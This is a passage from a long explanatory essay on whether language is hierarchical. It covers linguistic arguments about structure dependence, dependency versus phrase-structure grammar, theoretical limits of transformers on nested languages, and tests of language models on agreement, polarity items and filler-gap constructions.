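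For meaning, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rules that connect syntax with meaning never use linear order.
2. Linear rules would be simpler to compute than structural ones.
3. If order were available, some of these simpler rules would turn up.
4. So order is not available.

Premise 1 covers every such rule in every language, so one real counterexample would refute it. The descriptive claim is much safer, because a counterexample would only require an exception for that one rule and would not change how the accordion question is formed.

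Premise 3 is also doubtful. If a rule never appears in any language, that is some evidence that speakers' minds can't compute it, but the rule may just not be useful. A listener can learn little about what *not* negates by counting words, so languages might lack linear rules even if every speaker's mind could compute them.

Everaert and colleagues then infer that language is mainly an instrument of thought, with communication as a secondary use. They point out that after hearing *They asked if the mechanics fixed the cars*, one can ask *How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?* but not *How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?* The second question would be useful and its meaning is clear, but the grammar doesn't permit it. This suggests that ease of communication doesn't determine every rule, but it doesn't show whether semantic interpretation can use word order.

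### Google Translate in 2015

The same article uses Google Translate to illustrate what goes wrong when a system relies on strings. On 8 June 2015, the service translated the French sentence *La pomme mange le garçon*, "The apple eats the boy", as "the boy eats the apple". It did fairly well with the Dutch sentence *De man van mijn tante kust de vrouw*, translating it as "The husband of my aunt kissing the woman". But the corresponding question, *Kust de man van mijn tante de vrouw?*, became "Shore man of my aunt's wife?" because *kust* can mean "kisses" or "coast", and the system used the second meaning.

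According to Everaert and colleagues, the system looked for the English string E that gave the highest value to

P(E) × P(D | E)

where D is the sentence to be translated. The first factor is how probable E is as English, and the second is how probable D is as a counterpart of E. Suppose, to invent a number, that *the boy eats the apple* is 10,000 times as probable in English as *the apple eats the boy*. The second factor would then have to favour the literal translation by more than 10,000 to 1 for the apple to do the eating.

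Google began replacing this system with neural networks in 2016, so the example is now historical and shows how one statistical method failed. The newer systems also learn from strings, namely sentences paired with their translations, but they translate far better. The 2015 failure therefore resulted from how the system used its strings, and not simply from learning from them.

### Where order seems to matter

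Some rules do appear to use word order. Many English speakers say *Either the players or the coach is to blame* but *Either the coach or the players are to blame*. The verb agrees with the nearer alternative. Linguists call this closest-conjunct agreement, and languages such as Hindi and Slovenian have more extensive versions of it.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that agreement belongs to pronunciation, where word order is available. The choice between *is* and *are* does not change who might be to blame. The rule also depends on structure. In *Either the players or the coach of the girls is to blame*, the nearest noun is *girls*, but the verb agrees with *coach*. A speaker has to identify the two alternatives before choosing the nearer one.

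This reply is reasonable for agreement, but if linguists treat every rule that refers to word order as part of pronunciation, no evidence can count against the strong claim. A fair test therefore needs a rule that concerns meaning.

*I told nobody anything* is fine, but *I told anybody nothing* isn't. The rule "the negative word must come first" describes this contrast exactly. A rule based on c-command describes it only if the first object is higher in the tree than the second. If both objects attach at the same point, each c-commands the other, and both sentences should be fine. Merge combines only two items at a time, so one object must be higher, but this doesn't determine which one.

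Generative linguists have proposed trees that put the first object above the second, partly because of contrasts like this one. In *Syntax* (2025), the textbook he discusses in the interview, Gibson objects that linguists give no empirical evidence for assuming that every branch of a tree splits in two. The *nobody anything* contrast could be that evidence, but only if we have already ruled out word order as the explanation, so it would be circular to use the contrast to rule out word order.

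People also make mistakes that seem to follow word order. Speakers sometimes say *The colour of the stripes are wrong*, making the verb agree with the nearby *stripes*. Readers in a hurry may accept *The book I did not buy appealed to anybody*, even though *not* is in the wrong place to allow *anybody*. Everaert and colleagues address misplaced negation in a single sentence, saying that such effects are rather independent of the structural rule.

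That is a good enough answer for the descriptive claim. Speakers usually recognize these mistakes when they look again, and without a rule there would be no mistake. The errors matter more for the psychological claim, because they show that words in structurally irrelevant positions can affect what people say and accept. Memory might explain this without a linear rule. Gibson concludes that the difficulty of connecting distant words seems to depend on how similar those words are to the ones between them. A speaker who has built the right tree could still mix up two nouns when looking for the subject.

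### Sequences in everyday use

A broader objection is that people seldom use hierarchy in ordinary conversation and reading. *How Hierarchical is Language Use?* (Frank, Bod and Christiansen, 2012) argues that sequential structure explains much of language use, often without hierarchical processing. It also appeals to simplicity and evolutionary continuity, since a theory with fewer specialized mechanisms has less evolution to explain. For example, according to a University of Amsterdam summary (2012), speakers can treat *bread and water* as a ready-made unit, but probably not *water and bread*. On this account, people understand even complex sentences by combining such units in sequence.

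Some of the evidence comes from reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so researchers can check which model's probabilities best match the delays. In *Insensitivity of the Human Sentence-Processing System to Hierarchical Structure*, Frank and Bod compared probabilistic phrase-structure grammars, Markov models, and echo state networks, a kind of neural network that takes in words one after another. They classed the last two as purely sequential, and concluded that human sentence processing is insensitive to hierarchical structure.

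This test compares particular models, not hierarchy and sequence in general. A crude grammar could predict reading times badly even if readers build hierarchical structures. An echo state network may also represent more than word order, as may any other model that reads strings.

Brennan and Hale (2019), in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, got a different result from brain activity. They recorded electrical signals from people listening to an audiobook and compared the signals with three models' predictions about each word's part of speech. Predictions based on hierarchical structure helped explain the signals even after accounting for predictions based on sequence alone. Because the participants had no grammatical task to perform, this counts against the view that hierarchy matters only when "the language user is particularly attentive",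 a phrase Everaert and colleagues quote from the 2012 paper.

*Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language* (Nielsen and Christiansen, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports evidence of priming for sequences that are not constituents, such sequences being like *book about* in the example about the pope. In priming, recent exposure to a pattern makes it easier to process again. If people store patterns like this, their knowledge of language includes more than hierarchical structure.

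*Hierarchical Structure in Sequence Processing* points out that trees in human cognition often have both sequential and hierarchical structure. A listener hears a sequence and has to infer the hierarchy, with partial clues from intonation and from words such as *that*. Frank and colleagues may be right that people rely on sequences much of the time, which would limit the claim about how people process language, but *Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?* would still be ungrammatical.

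### Dependencies and constituents

Gibson accepts hierarchy, so his disagreement with Chomsky is different. In *Dependency syntax as the simplest theory of grammar*, Gibson (2026) argues that a language's syntax is just a set of dependency rules, without phrase structure or transformations (rules that turn one structure into another). He speculates that language models, like children, learn these rules from patterns in what they encounter.

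In dependency grammar, one word is the root of the sentence, and every other word depends on exactly one word, called its head. In *The stripes on the suit are blue*, the root is *are*. *Stripes* and *blue* depend on *are*, *on* depends on *stripes*, *suit* depends on *on*, and each *the* depends on its noun. These dependencies form a tree whose nodes are all words. The verb agrees with the noun that depends on it as its subject, so agreement is structure-dependent. The question rule is also structure-dependent, since the *is* that moves to the front is the root.

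Dependency grammar can also pick out many phrases, by taking a word together with everything below it. For example, *stripes* and the words below it form *the stripes on the suit*. Some common arguments for constituents therefore don't favour phrase structure over dependency grammar. A review article also called *Syntax* notes that *she* can appear in many of the same places as *David and Anson's sleepy cat*. This is evidence that the longer phrase is a unit, but dependency grammar can also pick out that unit, as the head *cat* with its dependents.

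The two theories differ over smaller units. In the phrase-structure grammar that Gibson gives for *the big dog beside me*, *big* combines with *dog*, *the* with *big dog*, and *beside me* with the result. In the dependency tree, *the*, *big* and *beside* all depend directly on *dog*, and *big dog* is not a unit. Osborne argues in *Reply to discussion notes* that most textbook tests for constituents support full phrases but give little support to the smaller units inside them.

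The phrase *blue striped suit* shows that grouping matters, but not that the groups have to be constituents. A dependency tree captures both of the phrase's meanings without treating *striped suit* as a unit. The suit is blue if *blue* depends on *suit*, and the stripes are blue if *blue* depends on *striped*.

*Second blue ball* is better evidence for constituents. *Hierarchy in language interpretation* reports two experiments in which people interpreted phrases like this by their hierarchical structure rather than their surface order. They looked for the second of the blue balls, not a ball that was both second in the row and blue. Phrase structure expresses this directly as (second (blue ball)). In a dependency tree, both adjectives depend on *ball* under either interpretation, so something else has to specify that *blue* applies first. A dependency grammarian could say that the nearer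 adjective applies first, but this would give word order a role in meaning. Gibson acknowledges that phrase structure may have an advantage in pairing rules of syntax with rules of meaning.

The ungrammatical sentence *Anybody did not call* raises a similar problem. *Not* and *anybody* both depend on *did*, so a rule requiring *anybody* to be somewhere below the word that *not* depends on would wrongly accept the sentence. In a phrase-structure tree, *not* is inside the predicate *did not call* and *anybody* is outside it, so *not* does not c-command *anybody*, and a rule requiring c-command correctly rejects the sentence. Dependency grammar can reject it too, but it needs an extra condition, such as one about subjects.

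Some evidence from Swiss German favours dependencies. The clause meaning "that we let the children help Hans paint the house" has the order "that we the children Hans the house let help paint". *The children* goes with *let*, *Hans* with *help* and *the house* with *paint*, so lines drawn between them cross. In *if … either … or … then*, the lines don't cross, because *either … or* sits inside *if … then*. Ordinary phrase-structure rules can't produce crossed links, but dependency grammar can. This doesn't rule out every theory with phrases. Gibson notes that a more elaborate one, Combinatory Categorial Grammar, can also produce crossed links.

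Gibson's main evidence is that the links between words and their heads tend to be short. In *Mary threw away the important documents that she brought home yesterday*, the distances between each word and its head add up to 18 words. One random reordering gives a total of 40, and another that avoids crossed links gives 28. Gibson reports that Futrell and colleagues compared sentences in 53 languages with random reorderings of them. The real sentences had shorter links on average in every language, though only slightly shorter in some, such as Korean. Words seem to be ordered so that people don't have to hold a connection in memory for long. This makes order important to grammar, but defenders of Merge can attribute the preference for short links to the step that puts words in sequence. The evidence also doesn't rule out phrase structure, which Gibson concedes can explain the same kinds of facts,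 though perhaps less clearly.

The claim that dependency grammar is "the simplest" theory has drawn criticism. LiLaCom's *A Brief Informal Comment upon Gibson(2026)* (2026), a blog post, objects that generative linguists long ago gave up the kind of phrase-structure grammar that Gibson attacks, and that nobody can compare the simplicity of two theories without a common measure. For example, a tarantula has more legs than a person, but this doesn't make it more complex. Fujita replied to Gibson in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and Gibson responded there without changing his conclusion.

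The objection about measurement is strong. Dependency trees have fewer nodes, but a grammar also has to account for *second blue ball* and *Anybody did not call*, and the conditions it needs for these count towards its complexity. Merge is even shorter to state than dependency grammar, but it leaves labels and word order to other parts of the theory.

It helps to keep four ideas apart:

| Idea | What it says | Evidence that bears on it |
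|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Some parts of a sentence are inside or below others | The accordion question |
| Constituency | Groups of words are units, including groups smaller than a full phrase | *Second blue ball* |
| Dependency | Every word except the root depends on one head word | Crossed links in Swiss German |
| Merge | One operation builds sentences as unordered sets of two | Gaps that behave like copies, and meaning that ignores order |

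None of the four constructions requires Merge. An ordinary phrase-structure tree has a left-to-right order, but a rule can refer to the tree without using that order. To support Merge in particular, linguists have to show that the structure has no order, not merely that most rules ignore it. Similarly, if a language model tracks which noun belongs to which verb across a nested clause, that is evidence of hierarchy, but a dependency tree would account for it just as well as a set built by Merge.

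## Whether a network that reads strings can compute trees

One version of the impossibility claim is that a transformer's design rules out hierarchical computation. If that were true, no amount of text could help, because training changes the weights but not the design. Mathematicians have studied this version directly and found that transformers can handle a good deal of nesting. Their limits do not fall where Chomsky's contrast between finite-state and nested languages would suggest.

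### Matching brackets

Most of the results concern context-free languages. A context-free grammar is a list of rules that each replace a single symbol, regardless of its neighbors, with a string of symbols. The four rules for the mirror-image language are an example, as are the two rules that build *a girlfriend of the man from the team*. Such grammars can't produce the crossed links of Swiss German, but they can describe most of the nesting in English.

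The standard test case is a language of matched brackets, also called a Dyck language. With two types of bracket it needs three rules:

S → ( S ) S  S → { S } S  S → nothing

These rules produce `({})()` but not `({)}`, where the round bracket closes while the curly one inside it is still open. *If … then* and *either … or* behave like two types of bracket, so a device that can match brackets can also pair the words in Chomsky's nested conditionals.

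A device recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others. To recognize matched brackets, a device can give each opening bracket a depth, the number of brackets open at that point, including itself. It then compares each closing bracket with the nearest earlier opening bracket at the current depth and checks that their types agree. In `({)}`, the round bracket closes at depth 2, but the nearest opening bracket at depth 2 is curly, so the device rejects the string. This method suits attention, which can make all the comparisons at the same time. Hayakawa and Sato proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognize matched brackets of any number of types, nested to any depth, according to *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026). The proof allows the network to store its numbers slightly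 more precisely as strings get longer.

An earlier and better-known result seems to contradict this, but the theorems don't conflict, because they describe different idealized networks. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size can't recognize matched brackets of two types if each attention operation reads only one position. Such a network can't count, so it can't work out depths. For ordinary attention, which mixes information from many positions, Hahn proved only that changing one symbol has less effect as the string grows. Since one wrong bracket should turn a yes into a no at any length, the network's confidence has to fall on long strings, even if its answers are right. Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that a rescaling step found in real transformers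 can restore the confidence.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found a more general limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. Any transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numbers of the same modest precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

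A slightly larger class, NC¹, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. One of its hardest problems is deciding whether a formula such as ((true or false) and (false or false)) is true. The first round of evaluation reduces this formula to (true and false), and the second reduces that to false. A balanced formula with 1,000 values takes ten rounds, and one with a million takes twenty, so a fixed number of layers seems bound to be too few for long enough formulas. The true formulas form a context-free language, and Jerad and colleagues note that no fixed-depth transformer can recognize it unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

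This limit supports the impossibility claim less than it seems to, because it also applies to some finite-state languages. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone reads out a list of swaps. A machine with five states, one for each cup, can track the ball through a list of any length. A fixed-depth transformer can't, again unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Yet the transformer can match brackets nested to any depth, which no finite-state machine can do. The transformer has trouble with long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, and hierarchy is only one source of such chains.

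The limit also doesn't apply to strings below a given length. A network with enough layers for strings of 1,000 words has enough for nearly any sentence anyone has written.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and events in 2026 have given reason not to take conjectures on trust. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses two recent major results in complexity theory: the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results had assumed, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Neither settles whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The problem is also absent from the headings of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October. In November, *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) described a chain of classes that starts with TC⁰ and logarithmic space, and reported that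 nobody had proved any class in it to be strictly smaller than the next. NC¹ lies between those first two classes, so a proof that it differs from TC⁰ would have separated them. The limits on formulas and cups therefore still depend on a conjecture, though one that most specialists believe.

### Getting past the limit

Two ways to give a transformer more computation are looping, which runs the same layers repeatedly, and padding, which adds blank tokens after the input as working space. *Looped Transformers* (2026) summarizes a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that separates their effects. With a fixed number of layers, any polynomial amount of padding keeps the network within TC⁰, while more loops take it into classes that allow more layers.

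Jerad and colleagues combined the two and proved that a transformer can recognize every context-free language if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Their method cuts a sentence's tree so that no piece has more than half of it, then cuts each piece the same way. A tree with 1,000 nodes takes about ten rounds. The drawback is that the padding grows with the sixth power of the length, because the network must track every possible way to divide the string. Ignoring constant factors, a 20-word sentence would need 64 million blank tokens. If the grammar gives each string at most one tree, the padding grows only with the cube of the length, or 8,000 tokens for the same sentence, but the network needs more loops.

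Intermediate reasoning steps are the more familiar method. In the cup problem, a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to follow one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that an idealized transformer can recognize every finite-state language if it may write a number of steps proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps may grow as any power of the length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include recognizing any context-free language, since standard parsing methods take time proportional to the cube of the length.

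Other designs have different limits. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, which update a running memory one token at a time, can recognize everything in NC¹ with a fixed number of layers and enough padding. So the mathematical version of the impossibility claim fails for the networks people use. The part that remains concerns one design, run in one way, on unlimited input.

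### What training finds

Training may not find weights that solve a problem, even when a theorem proves that such weights exist. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to classify strings from several context-free languages. The table gives the best accuracy from five training runs, in per cent.

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*s followed by equally many *b*s | 90 | 94 | 93 |
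| Brackets of one type | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Brackets of two types | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, operator between its inputs | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, operator after its inputs | 67 | 75 | 75 |

In theory, looping should help most in the last row, and it does. A looped network can also, in theory, get that row completely right, but the trained ones reached only 75 per cent. Fixed-depth networks can likewise represent perfect solutions for both bracket languages, yet even the best runs made many mistakes. These networks learned from labelled strings rather than by predicting the next symbol, so the scores aren't a direct guide to language models. They do show how far what a network learns may fall short of what it can represent.

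In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) got much better results from next-symbol prediction. They invented grammars with seven levels, in which the top symbol expands into two or three symbols of the next level, each of those expands the same way, and so on down to a string of 1s, 2s and 3s. The strings are typically a few hundred symbols long, and their phrases are hard to identify from nearby symbols. In one grammar, *1 2* is a complete phrase of one type and *1 2 1* is a complete phrase of another, so a reader who sees *1 2 1* can't tell where the phrase ends without looking much further.

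The networks had the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, or variants of it. They started from random weights and trained on 4.9 billion symbols, with no trees and no marks between phrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave them the first 50 symbols of a new string, the networks usually completed it in line with the whole grammar. Memorization can't explain this, because the hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

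To look for the trees, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe, a small model that reads a property from a network's internal activations. Their probe was linear, meaning that it could only take weighted sums of the activations, and it had to name the phrase that each symbol belonged to at each level. These are its accuracies for the hardest grammar, in per cent:

| Size of phrase | Original GPT-2 design | Newer position encoding | Fixed attention | Untrained network |
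|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Second smallest | 97.6 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| Middle | 94.3 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| Second largest | 88.4 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| Largest | 85.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The untrained network is an important control because, if the probe had done the parsing by itself, it should have done about as well on random activations. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the probe could also read the boundaries between phrases almost perfectly. At the last symbol of a phrase, the activations at that position and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the phrase, so the information is where a parser would need it.

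Attention also followed phrase boundaries. After subtracting the attention due only to the distance between two positions, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the end of one phrase attended strongly to the end of the phrase just before it. A textbook parser needs this connection. To establish that a stretch of text is a phrase of type A, it finds a B, finds a C right after it, and applies the rule that A consists of B and C. For the network to do the same, the end of C would have to attend to the end of B, where B is recorded.

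This is suggestive, but I would put less weight on it than on the probe.

The "fixed attention" network averages the symbols in windows of set lengths, so it can't single out the ends of phrases. The probe still found the phrases in this network about as well as in the others. The network's predictions were somewhat less accurate than those of the network with the newer position encoding. A network can therefore encode the tree without attending to phrase boundaries, though attending to them may help.

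The grammars also lack recursion. Each type of phrase belongs to one level and contains only types from the level below, so no phrase contains another of its own type, and no string is longer than 729 symbols. The experiment shows that a network can learn hidden phrases from strings alone, contrary to the impossibility claim, but not that it could handle nesting at depths absent from its training data.

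In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of the three bottom symbols with a set of words from a vocabulary of 300. The network's first layer grouped words from the same set together. Pereira's model had also learned word classes from plain text, but this network learned the phrases too.

### The right strings and the right trees

The theorems about recognition concern weak generative capacity, or whether a device accepts the right strings. Everaert and colleagues call this notion "unnatural, unformulable, and inapplicable" for natural language. Their two grammars for *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on show how a device could get all the strings right and still leave the structure open:

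Grammar A: S → aB  B → Sb  S → ab

Grammar B: S → Ab  A → aS  S → ab

The two grammars group *aabb* differently, but if each uses the rule S → *ab* half the time, both give *ab* a probability of 1/2, *aabb* 1/4 and *aaabbb* 1/8. A network could learn these probabilities perfectly from text that gives no evidence of which grammar produced it. It might not use phrases at all, since it could count the *a*s and check that the same number of *b*s follow.

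Asking whether a network has the right tree for *aabb* therefore makes little sense unless something other than the strings determines which tree is right. In English, meaning often determines this. *A blue striped suit* has two trees because it has two meanings, and we couldn't discover this from a list of acceptable phrases.

But language models read continuous text, where the meaning of a phrase affects the text around it. After *a blue striped suit*, a writer might mention the white cloth between the stripes, which makes sense under only one grouping. A model that keeps track of the grouping will predict such continuations better. Strings can thus carry evidence about trees if they are long enough to include what people go on to say. They carry no evidence about differences that never affect any text, such as the difference between grammars A and B.

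Having the right trees would then mean that the network's activations differ wherever the structures differ, and that those differences affect its output. A probe can establish only that the information is there. It would be much better evidence that the network uses the tree if altering the activations that mark the end of a phrase made the network continue the string as if the phrase had ended elsewhere. The activations wouldn't have to look like a tree, since in the bracket procedure a list of which bracket closes which is enough to reconstruct the whole hierarchy.

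### How deep people can go

*The tailor the actor the critic mocked hired quit* is grammatical, but few people understand it at first. The critic mocked the actor, the actor hired the tailor, and the tailor quit. Linguists call this centre-embedding, because each clause sits in the middle of another. *Constraints on Multiple Center-Embedding of Clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) reports at most three levels in writing and almost no multiple centre-embedding in speech. People don't always notice when they fail to understand such sentences. *Memory Limitations and Structural Forgetting* (Gibson and Thomas, 1999) reports that readers rated some of them no worse when the middle verb phrase was missing.

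*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz et al., 2021) compares transformers with people on agreement in nested clauses. In *The stripes that the tailor likes are blue*, the correct form is *likes*, not *like*, and the models were nearly perfect on such sentences. In *The stripes that the tailor near the mirrors likes are blue*, three more words separate *tailor* from its verb, and the models fell below chance, choosing the wrong form more often than the right one. People also make mistakes on such sentences, but those tested in an earlier experiment did better than the models.

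In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) objected that the comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions and substantial training before the test, while the models were tested without instructions or examples. When Lampinen added a short prompt with example sentences before each test, large models did better than the people had, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The improvement didn't depend on the particular words or structures in the prompt. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

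The reply is convincing about this comparison. If a person's early mistakes are a matter of performance, a model's mistakes without preparation could be too. The examples in the prompt might have taught the models something about the task, but the training could have done the same for the people. This doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reasons.

If people manage only a few levels of nesting, it is odd to require unlimited depth of a network before crediting it with hierarchy. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao et al., 2021) proves that a transformer with D + 1 layers can recognize matched brackets nested up to D deep, even when each attention operation reads only one position, as in Hahn's negative result. The memory needed at each position grows only with the logarithm of the number of bracket types.

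A language with limited nesting is finite-state, so a defender of Chomsky can argue that success on it proves little. But a finite-state machine for ten types of bracket nested five deep needs at least 100,000 states, one for each way to have five brackets open. A sixth level multiplies that number by ten, while Yao and colleagues' network needs one more layer. Chomsky, too, preferred nested rules to finite-state grammars because they are more compact.

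Unlimited recursion is a property of a grammar, and no brain or computer with limited memory can display all of it. A more reasonable test is whether a system can handle deeper nesting than its training examples contained, or deeper nesting than usual when it has more working space. People pass the second part with pencil and paper. A language model can similarly write out intermediate steps, but these would help little if it had only stored a separate answer for each familiar pattern.

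## Whether language models follow structure-dependent rules

Theorems and artificial grammars don't show what a model has learned from ordinary English. To find out, researchers test language models much as psychologists test people, often with minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one is grammatical. A model that follows the relevant rule should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

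Take *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* and *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*. Everything before the verb is the same, so it is enough to compare the verbs. Suppose, to invent numbers, that a model gives *are* a probability of 1/8 and *is* a probability of 1/32 at that point:

surprisal of *are* = −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

surprisal of *is* = −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits

The model passes by 2 bits, which means it gives *are* four times the probability of *is*. Neither probability is high, because *were*, *had* and many other words could also come next, but the test only compares the two. To compare whole sentences, researchers add up the surprisals of all the words in each, and the sentence with the lower total is more probable.

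The noun nearest the verb is *cabinet*, so a model that relied on neighbouring words would favour *is*. People sometimes make this mistake too. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir attribute people's mistakes to hurry or distraction, but a model's to faulty knowledge. This seems too quick. Large models did much better on nested clauses after seeing a few examples, so a wrong answer without examples doesn't settle what a model has learned.

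### Agreement

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg began this line of work in 2016 with LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and keep a running memory. They tested whether a network could predict if the verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. A network trained specifically for this task made few mistakes overall, but it made more when nouns of the opposite number came before the verb. Networks trained only to predict the next word did considerably worse on these hard cases.

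Even a correct answer could have come from meaning. Because dogs bark and trees don't, a model might connect *dogs* with *bark* without any rule about subjects. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, producing nonsense like *The ideas near the fork sleep*. Their LSTMs had been trained only to predict words. Without useful cues from meaning, they still chose the right verb form much more often than chance in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, though less often than in the real sentences.

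### Benchmarks

Researchers then collected many such tests into benchmarks. The best known, BLiMP, appeared in 2020. *RuBLiMP* (2024), which introduces a Russian counterpart, describes BLiMP as 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs covering 12 phenomena, including agreement, gaps and words such as *anybody*. BLiMP's pairs combine sentence templates with words from a dictionary. A Japanese benchmark uses examples from linguistics publications. The Russian one alters sentences from real text and leaves out those that models may have seen in training, since a model could prefer a sentence simply because it has memorized it.

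Language models now handle agreement well in languages with plenty of text. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages. Models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8 per cent on the benchmark's European languages, according to *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026). Larger models still do poorly in some languages with little text.

Polarity items, words like *anybody* that generally need a negation, can be harder for models than agreement. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items in many languages and compares the scores with agreement scores from MultiBLiMP. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy on polarity items and then on agreement, in per cent, where chance is 50.

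| Language | Goldfish | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | OLMo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 91.5 / 98.4 | 93.6 / 96.0 | 85.1 / 91.0 | 55.3 / 79.7 |
| Armenian | 95.2 / 98.4 | 97.6 / 97.9 | 92.9 / 98.4 | 45.2 / 86.9 |
| Greek | 93.1 / 98.8 | 96.6 / 99.5 | 92.0 / 99.3 | 69.0 / 96.9 |
| Slovak | 96.3 / 95.2 | 95.6 / 95.7 | 84.4 / 91.8 | 50.3 / 77.2 |
| Urdu | 95.0 / 96.4 | 96.7 / 97.5 | 98.3 / 97.5 | 83.3 / 96.5 |

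Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language, beats the far larger Llama 70B on polarity items in four of these five languages. The amount of training text in a language probably matters more here than model size. EuroLLM 9B, built mainly for the languages of the European Union, scores 6.4 per cent in Icelandic. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so something about the ungrammatical sentences must systematically lead this model to assign them higher probabilities. But there are only 47 Icelandic pairs, so each one changes the score by about two percentage points.

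A model could also have a high average score on a benchmark and still fail the few items that require hierarchy, which matter most to this dispute. *Copy First, Translate Later* reports that models scored as low as 17 per cent on some long-range dependencies in the Japanese benchmark.

### Fillers and gaps

In *I know what the lion devoured yesterday*, there is a gap after *devoured*, and linguists call *what* its filler. In general, a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler, which gives four combinations:

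| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. (grammatical) | I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. (ungrammatical) |
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured yesterday. (ungrammatical) | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. (grammatical) |

*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2022) measures how much the filler changes the surprisal of what follows the verb. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *yesterday*, straight after *devoured*, has a surprisal of 6 bits if the sentence has *what* and 11 bits if it has *that*. The filler has lowered the surprisal by 5 bits, as it should, because it makes a gap possible. Suppose also that *the gazelle* has a surprisal of 12 bits with *what* and 9 bits with *that*. The filler has then raised the surprisal by 3 bits, because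 the model assigns more probability to a gap after *what* and so less to an object.

Each comparison uses the same words in both contexts, so it doesn't matter that *yesterday* is more common than *gazelle*. The increase for *the gazelle* need not be large, since the gap could still come later, as in *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with*. People similarly read more slowly when they reach an object where they expected a gap.

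The basic test used 63 sentences with gaps in three positions: subject, object and object of a preposition. All four neural models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and two LSTMs) showed the expected pattern. Wilcox and colleagues also found the models had learned that a filler and its gap can be several clauses apart, and that their positions must satisfy hierarchical conditions.

They then tested islands, which are parts of a sentence where a gap can't occur even if there is a filler. An example is the relative clause in *I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday*. If a model has learned this restriction, *what* should not make a gap inside the clause more likely. The effect of the filler shrank inside islands.

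A network could produce such results by responding to complexity, without any knowledge of islands. Chowdhury and Zamparelli found in 2018 that a network gave low probabilities to sentences with island violations. But it also gave fairly low probabilities to grammatical questions such as *Did you see the lion that caught the gazelle?*, so they concluded that it was responding to complexity. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* replies that the probability of a whole sentence depends on many things, including what the network has learned about yes–no questions. Measuring the probability of one part of the sentence with and without a filler avoids that problem. Comparing the result with that for a similar sentence without an island helps to rule out complexity as the explanation.

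Lan and colleagues accept that models succeed in the simple cases, but they tested two harder constructions. One was the parasitic gap, which depends on another gap elsewhere in the sentence. The other was across-the-board movement, where one filler goes with a gap in each half of a coordination:

- Parasitic gap: *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.*
- Across-the-board movement: *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.*

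Both sentences become ungrammatical with *annoy you soon*, because *you* fills a position that must stay empty. Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They tested seven models, the smallest trained on 8.6 million words of speech to children. A model passed an item if it gave the grammatical continuation, such as *soon*, a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, such as *you*. GPT-3 passed 40.9 per cent of the parasitic-gap items and 71.6 per cent of the across-the-board items. No other model passed more than 18.1 per cent of the parasitic-gap items or 30.1 per cent of the across-the-board items.

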